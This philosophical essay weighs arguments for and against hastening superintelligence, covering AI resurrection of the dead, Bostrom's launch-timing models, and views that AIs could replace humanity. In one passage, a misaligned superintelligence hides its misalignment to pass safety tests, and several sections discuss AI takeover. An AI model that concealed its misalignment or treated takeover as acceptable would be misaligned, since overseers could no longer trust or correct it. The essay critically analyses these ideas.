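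1. A future AI collects everything it can about the past, including texts, videos, DNA from graves and brain scans.
2. It runs a simulation of human history and steers it towards known events. Homer, for example, has to write the *Iliad*.
3. Whenever someone in the simulation dies, the AI records the state of their mind.
4. It skips moments of unbearable suffering and works out only their after-effects.
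5. At the end, it has an approximate model of most people as they were when they died.
6. It moves these minds into a second simulation, perhaps resembling the afterlife they expected, and gradually teaches them about the real world.

Turchin argues that simulating all of humanity together would take fewer resources per person than simulating people separately. One person's life involves hundreds or thousands of others, whom the AI would have to simulate in part anyway. A single record can also be evidence about many people. For example, if a town had a tower, everyone who lived there knew about it. He thinks the resources of one solar system would be enough. He also thinks the AI would need enormous computing power more than extreme intelligence, and that this would make it safer.

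The proposal assumes that a copy of a person is that person if it is functionally indistinguishable from the inside. Turchin and Chernyakov write a person as P(I, N), where I is the information in their mind and N is anything else that might make them the same person, such as a soul or an unbroken stream of consciousness. A person is resurrected if someone with the same I and N exists after their death. If there is no N, recovering I is enough. Turchin and Chernyakov would allow small errors, comparable to what a person forgets overnight.

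Most of that information is gone, however. Turchin expects good results for people who lived recently, but uncertainty grows exponentially further back. Where almost no trace of someone remains, he says the AI would have to invent them at random or use a "non-player character", like a background character in a video game. This is a serious problem for the debt argument, because the people with the strongest claims often left the fewest records. A slave whose owner never wrote down her name would be much harder to restore than a rich man who films his whole life, and she might be replaced by a non-player character.

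### Filling the gaps at random

Turchin's solution to the problem of lost information assumes that many universes exist. Suppose Bob wants to bring back his friend John, but remembers only that John's surname was Smith or Simpson. An AI chooses between the two names with a quantum coin flip. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, both outcomes happen, so John Smith returns in half of the resulting branches, and John Simpson, who never lived in Bob's world, appears in the other half.

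There is also a universe just like Bob's except that his friend really was John Simpson, and the Bob there flips the same coin. Across the two universes, the total amounts of John Smith and of John Simpson are each ½ + ½ = 1. The two Bobs can never communicate, but each does his part because he expects the other to do the same.

A real mind would have far more than one gap. If 100 independent yes-or-no facts were missing, the chance of guessing them all correctly would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Turchin accepts that an astronomical number of universes would have to take part. He also accepts that Bob could skip the work and hope others do it, and suggests that those with more resources could make up for those who don't take part. If there are no other universes, he says the result is only partly satisfying, because Bob's copy of John would be imperfect from John's own point of view.

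Even if the physics is right, this is a strange way to settle a debt. A government that tried it would almost always restore a stranger and rely on another government, in a universe it can't contact, to restore its own victim. That looks more like Lambrecht's third-party compensation than making amends.

### Rescuing people from past suffering

Turchin's second proposal is meant to address suffering that has already happened. In *Back to the Future*, he recalls hearing screams one night from a burning flat, where a young girl died behind barred windows. He asks whether anyone could still help people like her.

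Let S(t) stand for a moment of her agony. Far in the future, a benevolent superintelligence creates 1,000 copies of a next moment, S′(t+1), in which she remembers the pain but it has stopped or greatly eased. S(t) then has 1,001 successors, and the pain continues in only one of them. Turchin concludes that she should expect relief with a probability of 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. The superintelligence gives each copy a happy life, perhaps merging some of them later to save computation. If the original is still in pain, the superintelligence repeats the process for her next moment. Even one copy per moment would eventually be enough, because after ten rounds the chance of still being in the original is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

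This proposal needs a stronger assumption about identity than the simulation does. Turchin assumes that one moment continues another if it contains a memory of that other moment, even if nothing in the remembered moment caused it and centuries separate the two. He also assumes that the girl should reason as if she were picked at random from all the copies. And since the AI can't know exactly who suffered, it would have to rescue every possible sufferer, which again requires cooperation across universes.

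Turchin first suggested copying the moment of agony itself. When he posted that version on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, commenters pointed out that it would create huge numbers of people in agony in order to save them. He revised it to copy only the next, better moment. Another commenter called the plan a trick without ethical value, because the person who suffered still suffered. Turchin replied that this objection holds only if identity depends on a particular physical brain, though he added that he didn't completely endorse the alternative.

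His reply doesn't seem to answer the objection. Even on his own theory, S(t) still happens and hurts just as much, and he concedes that the number of suffering moments doesn't fall. The original girl at t+1 remembers S(t) at least as well as the copies do, so she has as good a claim to be the same person who suffered it, and she is still burning. The proposal might give the girl a good future as a kind of compensation, but it wouldn't cure her past suffering, and Horkheimer's point about closed injustice still holds.

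### Whether the creditor comes back

Both proposals fail as repayment if a copy is a different person. One commenter on the forum said that if they were suffering intensely, it would be no comfort that people who used to be just like them were now very happy. The commenter cared about the continuation of their own brain. Turchin regards such views as reasonable but thinks that if there is no soul, a copy is as good as the original.

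Turchin and Chernyakov argue that even if identity needs something besides information, that extra thing could help with resurrection, because a soul might outlive the body and an unbroken physical process might continue elsewhere. But if identity depends on the continuity of a person's brain, this doesn't help people whose brains rotted centuries ago. The AI would then create new people who wrongly remember being the victims. These people might have happy lives, but the debtors would still owe the dead whatever they owed before.

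If a copy is the original, the simulation has a different problem, because accurately copying a slave requires accurately simulating her life, including her suffering. Turchin admits that reducing the suffering makes the copy less accurate. An AI that could predict the effects of every bad experience without simulating it wouldn't need the simulation at all. He would therefore skip the worst moments and sometimes guess at their effects. For instance, the AI could choose at random whether a man pays for a dental implant, instead of simulating the night of toothache that might lead him to do so.

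But he sets the threshold for skipping very high, around the level of burning to death. Decades of forced labour and hunger would mostly fall below it, so the slave would live through them again, and this time whoever ran the simulation would be responsible. Lowering the threshold would spare her this, but also remove much of the life that made her who she was.

The dead also could not consent to any of this. Turchin would let people opt out in advance and replace them with background characters, but the starved girl never had that chance. He also suggests overriding some refusals, arguing that refusing only raises a person's relative chance of falling into the hands of a hostile AI. This is a poor reason to ignore what someone has clearly said about her own life.

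A utilitarian might ask why anyone should resurrect the dead when the same resources could create new, happy people. Turchin answers that we don't apply this reasoning to the living. Society cares for terminally ill patients even though paying surrogate mothers to have healthy babies would be cheaper. He also appeals to the bonds between people and cites Fedorov's idea of a duty to our fathers. If we brought back only one woman, she would miss her own parents and owe them the same duty, and so on until everyone had returned.

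If we do owe the dead something, the answer is a good one, because helping other people doesn't fulfil an obligation to them. But the comparison with a terminally ill patient assumes that the dead have claims like hers, even though she is still alive to receive care and they are not. The argument also works only if the copy is the person who died. If it isn't, the AI would be creating a new person, and could just as well give that person better memories.

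### Whether the dead can wait

Even if all these problems have solutions and we owe it to the dead to bring them back with advanced AI, it doesn't follow that we should build it soon. The dead don't experience the wait, unlike a tenant who may go without things she needs while she waits for her deposit. A woman who died in 1850 would go straight from her last memory to her first new one, whether the gap was 200 years or 2,000.

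Turchin and Chernyakov say that, other things being equal, it is better to be resurrected earlier, because the world will have changed less and more social connections will remain. Someone who died in 1850 has already lost nearly all of those connections, though, and a later, more powerful AI might do a better job of resurrection.

The dead also have a great deal to lose from a catastrophe. Turchin and Chernyakov point out that humanity must survive and create a friendly AI before it can resurrect anyone. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe if we launch advanced AI now, and q the chance if we wait, including any other disaster that happens in the meantime. Let d be the share of recoverable people whom the delay makes unrecoverable. If all that matters is how many people we bring back, waiting is better when

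(1 − q)(1 − d) > 1 − p

If developing advanced AI now carries a 20% risk of disaster and waiting would cut that risk to 5%, waiting is better unless it loses more than about 16% of the dead people we could have restored. These numbers are only illustrative, but a delay of a few decades would probably do little to reduce the chance of restoring the long dead, because most of the information about them disappeared long ago.

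The second proposal gives even less reason to hurry. If a copied moment needs no causal link to the original, it makes no difference whether an AI creates it in 2100 or 3100. Turchin himself warns that a mistake in such a project could cause the suffering it was meant to prevent, and he doesn't want an AI to attempt it until the AI has proved benevolent.

The main exception is information that is disappearing now. Witnesses die, paper rots, and companies delete old accounts. Turchin and Chernyakov expect a future AI to start gathering such traces quickly, before they are lost. But people can save much of this information themselves by recording interviews, copying archives and storing DNA, and Turchin urges them to help preserve data about all of humanity in museums and archives. Fedorov would probably have agreed, since his essay *The Museum, Its Meaning and Mission* (published in English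 in 2015) called the museum the last remnant of the cult of ancestors and ranked only the remains of the dead above its contents.

Preservation could also help people who die from now on. Turchin and Chernyakov recommend freezing or chemically fixing their brains, and they cite an estimate that tissue kept at about −196°C could last for millions of years. Nobody knows whether current methods preserve enough of the brain for revival. The living also have a reason for haste that the dead don't, since they could lose years of life while they wait.

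## The argument from deaths that delay would allow

About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, millions of people who could have lived much longer would die during each year of delay. Bostrom's argument starts from these deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

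Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which a person can safely decline to play. Bostrom prefers to compare it to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill her today, but if it succeeds she gains many healthy years. If she refuses it, her risk of dying on any given day is small but soon adds up.

His analysis covers only people alive now and mostly concerns how long and how well they live. It leaves out future generations and what he calls arcane considerations, such as digital minds and aliens. He also treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event, although he thinks the real process may be gradual.

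### The 97% test

Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the catastrophe probability. Launching now raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The limit is this high because the assumed gain is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, people would have 60 years left instead of 40. The condition would then be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, so x would have to be below 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would rise to 67%.

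The test allows only two results, a long life or immediate death. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than 97%. But some outcomes could be worse than death, such as an inescapable tyranny that lasts for centuries. If an outcome of this kind has a 10% chance and is as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the limit on x falls to 77%.

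### How long to wait

The 97% test compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, so it leaves out the option of launching later. If safety research is making progress, waiting could make the launch safer, just as a patient can postpone surgery until surgeons get better at it.

Let p be the current catastrophe probability, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m0 the yearly chance of dying before launch, which is 1/40 or 0.025. Waiting another year has roughly three effects on the average person's life expectancy:

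- It costs m0 × (1 − p) × 1,400 years, because some people die before the launch that might have saved them.
- It gains r × p × 1,400 years, because the launch is safer.
- It gains one year of ordinary life before the 1,400 begin.

Waiting stops being worthwhile when the cost equals the gains, which happens at

p = m0 × (1 − 40/1,400) / (r + m0)

If r is 0.1, the risk falls by just under 10% a year, and the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19%. Starting from 50%, that takes about 9.5 years. When the risk is 50%, waiting another year takes away 17.5 years of life expectancy and adds about 71. When the risk is 10%, waiting another year takes away about 31 and adds only 15.

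Bostrom's Appendix A reaches the same rule by calculus. He writes life expectancy as a function of the launch date t and finds its maximum at

t = (1/r) × ln[ p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ]

where p0 is the starting risk and m1 is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, 1/1,400. In the example, waiting raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 900, even though about a fifth of the people now alive die first.

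The formula gives the longest waits when safety progress is moderate, and shorter ones when it is fast or slow. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by half every year, the wait is about four years, because most of the risk is soon gone. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best choice under the formula is to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

Assuming a constant death rate of 2.5% a year overstates how many people would die during a delay. That rate does give an average of 40 years left to live, but the 62 million deaths each year are only about 0.8% of humanity, because most people alive today are young and unlikely to die in the next decade. If we put 0.8% into the rule instead, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 7%, after about 20 years. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the best delay should be between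 9.5 and 20 years.

### Discounting, risk aversion and safety tests

The answer also depends on how people value the extra years. This table applies Bostrom's formulas to the same example, with a starting risk of 50%, an r of 0.1 and his original death rate.

| Assumptions | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life after launch | 19% | 9.5 years |
| Only 60 years of life after launch | 7% | 20 years |
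| 1,400 years, with later years discounted by 3% a year | 16% | 11.6 years |
| The same discount, and life after launch is twice as good | 26% | 6.7 years |
| The same discount, and life after launch is infinitely good | 35% | 3.4 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. It usually favours waiting, because most of the 1,400 years are far away and the danger of launching is near. But if life after launch would be much better than life now, an impatient person wants it to start sooner, so a higher discount rate can shorten the wait. The last row shows that even for an infinite prize, some risks are too high to justify launching while safety work is reducing the risk at a reasonable rate.

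Most people are also averse to risk. Few would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them on tails. Bostrom models this aversion with a typical estimate from health economics and finds that it delays launch modestly. If the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, with a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, people with this degree of risk aversion would wait until the risk fell to about 21%, compared with about 25% without it.

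However, this risk aversion is mild. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40% chance of dying today in return for doubling the discounted value of their remaining life. Many people would refuse that too, and the model's recommended launch date is too early for them.

The models so far assume that the risk is known. In another version, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and developers test the system each time safety work has cut its risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. The best policy is then to launch sooner after passes and later after failures.

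Bostrom finds that testing makes people better off in all eight of his scenarios, though the gains are small because he assumes the tests are infrequent and not very informative. In one scenario where the technology is already available, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, while the risk rises slightly from 15.4% to 16.9%.

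Tests are useful only if developers are willing to act on a failure, as he acknowledges. They might also be misleading. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence may know enough about its situation to hide its misalignment. A system that did so would pass these tests far more often than its true risk implies, so a run of passes would be weak evidence of safety.

### Developing quickly and pausing before deployment

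Bostrom sums up his advice to develop the capability quickly and pause before full deployment as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once researchers have the real system, because they can then test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. For now, they have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and 25% a year for the next year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that.

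If the technology were available today and progress slowed to 5% after the burst, the best pause would last 3.6 months at a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80%.

In the model, these pauses end exactly when safety progress slows, after 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years. The finding that a short pause is best therefore depends heavily on the assumption that most of the easy progress comes in the first 16 months. The assumption is plausible, but nobody has done safety research on a superintelligence, so there is no data on how long the easy progress would last. If it lasted five years, the recommended pause would probably be much longer.

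The burst can also be a reason to develop the technology sooner. Suppose the technology would arrive in five years by default, and launching it today would carry a 20% risk. If developers could have it today, the best plan would be to develop it now, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years ahead of the default date and at a risk of about 10%. In the model, the burst is just as productive after rushed development as after careful development, an assumption that seems optimistic.

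The period just before launch might also be unusually dangerous, for instance because weaker AI systems help people make bioweapons. Bostrom finds that doubling the death rate during this period would shorten the 6.3-year pause to 2.6 years.

### Priority to the worst off

Averages hide large differences between people. Using the simple rule with r at 0.1, an 80-year-old with eight years left would want to launch at any risk below about 55%, so she would launch immediately at 50%. A child with 70 years left would want to wait about 14 years, until the risk had fallen to 12%. (A real child would probably want to wait even longer, since very few children die in any given year.)

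Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch of advanced AI, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and are less able to wait. Populations in poor countries are younger, but he thinks people there will still die sooner on average than people in rich countries.

However, the old may not be worse off, since they have already had long lives. Bostrom answers with an example in which two people, aged 10 and 20, will both die at 30, but a single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to say that the younger one has a stronger claim to it.

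But without the drug, the child and the old woman would die at the same age. In an AI catastrophe, the child would die at 10 and the old woman at 80, and many people would think the child had lost more. A prioritarian who agrees has a reason to favor delay.

Bostrom also considers the view that a life is like a cup, which is full after about 70 years. On this view, the old have little to gain from a launch and the young have much to lose, so the best launch date would be significantly later. He replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might end. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but it provides little evidence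 about whether someone's 700th year would be worth as much as their seventh.

### Objections to the model

In the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom says in a footnote that the catastrophe probability could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A lottery that killed 97% of people and gave the other 3% another 1,400 years would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 42. It would therefore pass the model's test, although almost everyone would consider it monstrous.

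Launching at a 97% risk looks even worse than the lottery to anyone who cares at all about humanity continuing, because the lottery leaves about 240 million survivors. The problem remains at lower risks, since launching at 20% corresponds to a lottery that kills 1.6 billion people.

Bostrom has replied that the test shows only when launching would raise life expectancy, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He adds that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lives. The first reply is fair, but it means that the test can't establish a duty to launch. The point about allowing progress is less convincing, because a company that launches a superintelligence is taking an action that it knows may kill people.

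Another objection is that people want more than a long and pleasant life. Haggstrom complains that the paper considers people's well-being but mostly ignores their preferences. He suspects ordinary people would think you were insane if you asked them what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

Bostrom discusses concern for others. A grandmother may want to delay AI for her grandchildren's sake, but a young man may want to hurry it for his parents' sake, and Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. Haggstrom points out that this covers only concern for people alive today.

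A wish that humanity should survive does not cancel out in this way, and it belongs to people who exist now. If Feinberg was right that events after our deaths can defeat our interests, then even a person-affecting view should count it. Suppose that everyone alive cares about humanity's survival as much as they would care about 1,400 more years for themselves, and that humanity would survive the wait. In the earlier example, the best wait then rises from 9.5 years to about 17.5, and the risk at launch falls to about 9%. Few people may care that much, but even a weaker wish favours a longer wait. (Counting the interests of future people themselves would be a separate argument.)

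Medicine might lengthen our lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would be a strong reason to wait, and thinks specialised AI could produce the medical breakthrough. If we were confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. The risk of dying during that wait would be lower than the risk of dying in ten years at today's rates.

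But he treats such a breakthrough as a variation on the main model and never estimates how likely it is. He also doesn't compare the value of launching sooner with the value of spending the same effort on ageing research. These omissions matter because, in the surgery analogy, it makes a big difference whether a drug for the patient's condition is already in trials.

### Jones's growth models

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has approached the same trade-off through economic growth. In his 2024 model, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. If becoming ten times richer would make people only slightly happier, it is not worth much risk to their lives. The tolerable risk is much higher if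 AI also makes people live longer, since they would have more time to enjoy being rich.

Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends this model and finds that the case for accepting high risks is weaker if the economy can also grow without deploying AI. This parallels the objection about medicine, since in both cases the risk is less worth taking if we could get some of the benefits without taking it.

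In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that the United States effectively gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. Spread over two decades, this could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year on AI safety, depending on how effective the spending is. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

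In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without appealing to the distant future, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general.

Concern for people now alive is also a reason to speed up safety progress. In Bostrom's simple model, with a starting risk of 50%, raising the rate of safety progress (r) from 0.1 to 0.3 shortens the best wait before launch from about 9.5 years to 6.3, cuts the risk at launch from 19% to 7%, and raises life expectancy from about 900 years to 1,100. If money can buy safety progress that fast, someone who mainly wants to save the dying should want a great deal of it spent on safety.

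### From a prudent gamble to a duty

Suppose all the objections fail and launching at the right time would lengthen the average life. A patient who would live longer on average with bypass surgery would be sensible to have it, but she has no moral duty to, and her surgeon must not operate if she refuses.

A duty to launch would need some other source, such as a duty of beneficence. If you can save a drowning child and would only get your clothes wet, you must do it, and perhaps dying people have a similar claim on anyone who could build a superintelligence. But duties to rescue are weaker when the rescue endangers other people. A captain who hears a swimmer calling should normally turn back. If turning back has a 1-in-5 chance of sinking his ship with 50 passengers aboard, he doesn't have to and probably shouldn't.

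A defender of the argument can reply that the ship is already sinking, since all the passengers will die within decades anyway. This is the best thing about the surgery analogy, because the people facing the risk are also the people who stand to benefit. It makes the gamble much easier to defend than an ordinary case of endangering strangers for profit. It still doesn't explain why the captain may decide for everyone. (Whether developers need the consent of the people they endanger is a separate question.)

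If the model supports a duty to develop advanced AI, it also supports a duty to wait while the risk is too high. In the earlier example, launching immediately at 50% risk would reduce the average person's life expectancy by about 200 years compared with waiting.

Bostrom says his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. Nobody fully controls the timing, and attempts to change it could backfire. Haggstrom calls Bostrom's explicit focus on existing people "a kind of deniability clause" and worries that policymakers will take the paper literally. The worry is reasonable, since a slogan about moving quickly is easier to remember than a list of assumptions. But Bostrom is right about the limits of his argument, and anyone who cites it as proof of a duty to build advanced AI claims more than he does.

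### Whether slowing AI is murder

Andreessen goes much further when he calls deaths from any slowing of AI "a form of murder", a charge that Fortune (2023) quoted.

Murder normally means killing someone intentionally. A legislator who votes to slow AI doesn't kill the people who later die of cancer, or intend their deaths. If failing to prevent a death were enough for murder, an investor who funded a photo-sharing app instead of a malaria vaccine would be a murderer too.

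The charge makes more sense against people who stop others from helping. Someone who blocks an ambulance on its way to a heart attack patient is far more responsible for the patient's death than someone who never learned first aid. A government that banned AI development would be a bit like the person blocking the ambulance, but an engineer who quit an AI company, or a company that slowed its own work, would not.

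But blocking an ambulance is wrong partly because ambulances are fairly safe. If this one had no brakes and was heading for a crowd, stopping it could be right even if the patient died as a result. Drug regulators face a milder version of this choice. Patients die while a useful drug is in trials, and it is fair to complain when the trials take too long. But hardly anyone would call the trials murder, because they protect patients from drugs that don't work or that kill them.

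Andreessen's wording also covers delays meant to save lives. About 80 million people would die during the 1.3-year pause that is often optimal in Bostrom's model, but its purpose is to lengthen people's lives on average. A principle that counts such a pause as mass murder can't be right.

The argument is also one-sided. A reply in Fortune asked about the lives that AI could just as theoretically end, and a blog post, *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, points out that Andreessen doesn't use the word "murder" for deaths caused by a lack of oversight. If we count deaths from delay, we should count deaths from haste in the same way. If the probability of catastrophe is 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, waiting one more year lowers it by two percentage points. For a population of eight billion, that prevents 160 million expected deaths, while about 62 million people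 die during the wait.

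## Duties to future people and to artificial minds

Bostrom counts only people alive now when he estimates the best delay. On an impersonal view, possible future lives also count, including those that will exist only if we act in a certain way. Perhaps we have a duty to bring about a huge and happy future population, or to create artificial minds because their lives could be better than ours.

### The cost of a second's delay

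Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives we lose by taking longer to settle space. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, and used three rough figures:

- The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
- A computer running on the energy of one star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second.
- Simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second.

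The supercluster could therefore support 10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once. If each lived for a century, a century of delay would mean 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer per second. Bostrom also gives a more cautious estimate for people with ordinary bodies. If ten billion could live around each star, every second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

This looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry. Bostrom was writing about technology in general, but his reasoning would also apply to advanced AI if AI were the fastest way to reach other stars.

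### Safety before speed

Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because a delay loses only a small part of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that wipes out Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically limits what it can achieve.

If the future could last a billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, it would contain 3 × 10⁴⁵ lives at 10²⁹ lives per second. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would save 3 × 10⁴³ of them on average. A delay would have to last 3 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 10 million years, to lose that many. Bostrom says a one-point cut is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since galaxies last for billions of years.

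If the future could last T years and waiting would reduce the risk by Δ, the longest delay worth accepting is about Δ × T. The number of lives per second cancels out, so the result is the same for simulated minds and ordinary bodies.

In the earlier example, the risk starts at 50% and falls by just under 10% a year, and the best wait for people now alive was between 9.5 and 20 years. With a billion years at stake and no other dangers, the best wait would be about 177 years, and the risk at launch would be about 1 in 100 million. A 0.1% annual chance of some unrelated existential catastrophe would shorten the best wait to about 39 years, with a 1% risk at launch.

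If a great future requires advanced AI, the impersonal view favors building it eventually over halting permanently, but it gives very little reason to build it soon.

This conclusion depends on giving distant lives the same weight as present ones. If we discounted the future by 1% a year, each year of delay would reduce the future's total value by about 1%, and cutting risk by one percentage point would justify only about a year's delay. But utilitarians usually reject such discounting, since it's hard to see why someone's happiness should matter less because she is born later.

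### If AIs inherit the future

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks Bostrom's reasoning works for an asteroid, which could leave no civilisation behind, but not for AI. If a misaligned AI killed all humans, AIs might still settle the galaxy, and their lives might be worth as much as ours. He argues that a consistent utilitarian shouldn't care whether happy minds are biological or artificial.

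Barnett says that human extinction would be a terrible loss for the eight billion people who died, but denies that it would destroy nearly all future value. If he is right, we should mainly weigh the risk from AI against what AI could do for people alive today, and many people who want to delay AI on utilitarian grounds are just favouring their own species.

How much this weakens the case for safety depends on how good a future run by AIs would be. If we expected it to be 90% as good as one run by humans, a takeover would reduce the future's value by 10%. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of a million years instead of 10 million. The case for delay disappears only if we expect a future run by AIs to be almost exactly as good as one run by humans, or better.

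Barnett replies that we have little evidence either way and shouldn't assume that AIs would do worse. But on the impersonal view, this uncertainty is a good reason to do more research before handing over the galaxy, because ten years would take up only a hundred-millionth of a billion-year future. He also doubts that people would use the extra time well and fears the state powers that a pause might require. These practical objections are serious, but they don't show that the AIs' future would be as good as ours.

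One commenter discussing Barnett's post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argued that nearly all future value will come from deliberate efforts to create it rather than from ordinary economic activity. If so, how much value the future holds depends heavily on whether the AIs would want to make happy minds, and a misaligned AI might not.

### Whether humans should step aside

Barnett doesn't want AIs to replace us by force. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that we should arrange our own replacement peacefully. He assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds with every morally relevant trait that humans have, and that we could leave out our cruelty, irrational desires and ageing bodies. His argument then has four steps:

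1. It is wrong to make future generations much worse off for a small benefit to ourselves, even if our choice changes who those generations are.
2. There is no good reason to treat benefits differently, so we should make future generations much better off when it costs us comparatively little.
3. Artificial beings could have much better lives than humans and use fewer resources.
4. Once we can create such beings, we should therefore let humanity die out and leave our resources to them.

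Shiller rules out replacing humanity by force or suicide. In his proposal, humanity would dwindle as each generation had fewer children, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He says replacement would be "the good and decent thing" but declines to call it a duty.

He answers several objections. If some imperfection makes life more meaningful, we could give artificial beings the right amount. He thinks starting from scratch would be easier than improving humans, who would still need a lot of food and land. If diversity matters, artificial beings could be more varied than we are, and we could keep a few small human communities.

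These are reasonable answers if his assumptions are true. The condition that replacement must require comparatively little sacrifice from us is harder to meet, because many people want children and grandchildren more than almost anything else. The competition for resources might also be temporary. If Bostrom is right about what the supercluster could support, artificial minds could have almost all of it and leave Earth to us. Shiller himself says sceptics can treat his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

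Torres (2014), in *When Mass Suicide Might be Morally Right*, had already considered a stronger claim. If human extinction is so bad because it deprives future people of life, then failing to create a superintelligence might be just as bad, since it could be happier than all of humanity put together. But Torres saw that the same utilitarian reasoning would require us to let the superintelligence torture people if it enjoyed doing so enough. Most people will sensibly conclude that there is more to morality than maximising happiness.

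Other reasons to create artificial minds have nothing to do with their happiness. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that they could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. This might be a good reason to want artificial offspring, but people don't usually have a duty to make their own lives more meaningful.

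### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests we might have a reason to build superintelligence for the sake of beings that already exist. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more very powerful beings whose preferences dominate the universe at the largest scale. They might be advanced alien civilisations, a god, or whoever runs our world if it is a simulation.

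These beings might have norms, and Bostrom thinks we could have moral reasons to respect those norms, much as a guest should follow the rules of the house. A superintelligence could understand and follow such norms better than we can, so these beings may want us to build one, provided it would be cooperative.

Bostrom tentatively infers that the host would dislike delays that make it much more likely that we never build superintelligence. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, the leading developer voluntarily stops to check its safety measures, and competitors will catch up if it stops for too long. In the other, campaigners persuade governments to impose a worldwide moratorium. He thinks the moratorium is more likely to become permanent, because hostility to AI might harden and the enforcement agencies might gain power. But if a delay doesn't make it much more likely that we never build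 superintelligence, the host may prefer that we solve alignment first.

This is a very speculative basis for a duty. We don't know whether there is a host, and Bostrom admits it is unclear whether building superintelligence sooner would make the superintelligence more or less agreeable to one. He also says his paper leaves out considerations needed for a final judgement. At most, the argument gives a reason to build superintelligence carefully at some point.

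### The procreation asymmetry

Most people think that a couple has no duty to have a child just because the child would be happy, but that it would be wrong to have a child who would live for a few months in agony. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the procreation asymmetry, which Jan Narveson first formulated in 1967. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* describes it as the view that we may have no reason to create "happy" people, whose lives are worth living, but do have a reason not to create "miserable" people, whose lives aren't.

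If this is right, nobody has a duty to create artificial minds because they would be happy. Bostrom's 10²⁹ lives per second would no longer be a reason to hurry or to prioritize safety, so the case for caution would have to rest on people who exist now or will exist anyway.

The asymmetry is intuitive but hard to explain. If the misery in a life is a reason not to create it, the happiness in a life would seem to be a reason to create it. Frick (2014), in *'Making people happy, not making happy people'*, answers that our reasons to benefit people depend on their existing. He compares procreation to promising. We should keep the promises we make, but we don't have to make more promises just to keep them. We do have a reason not to make a promise we know we will break.

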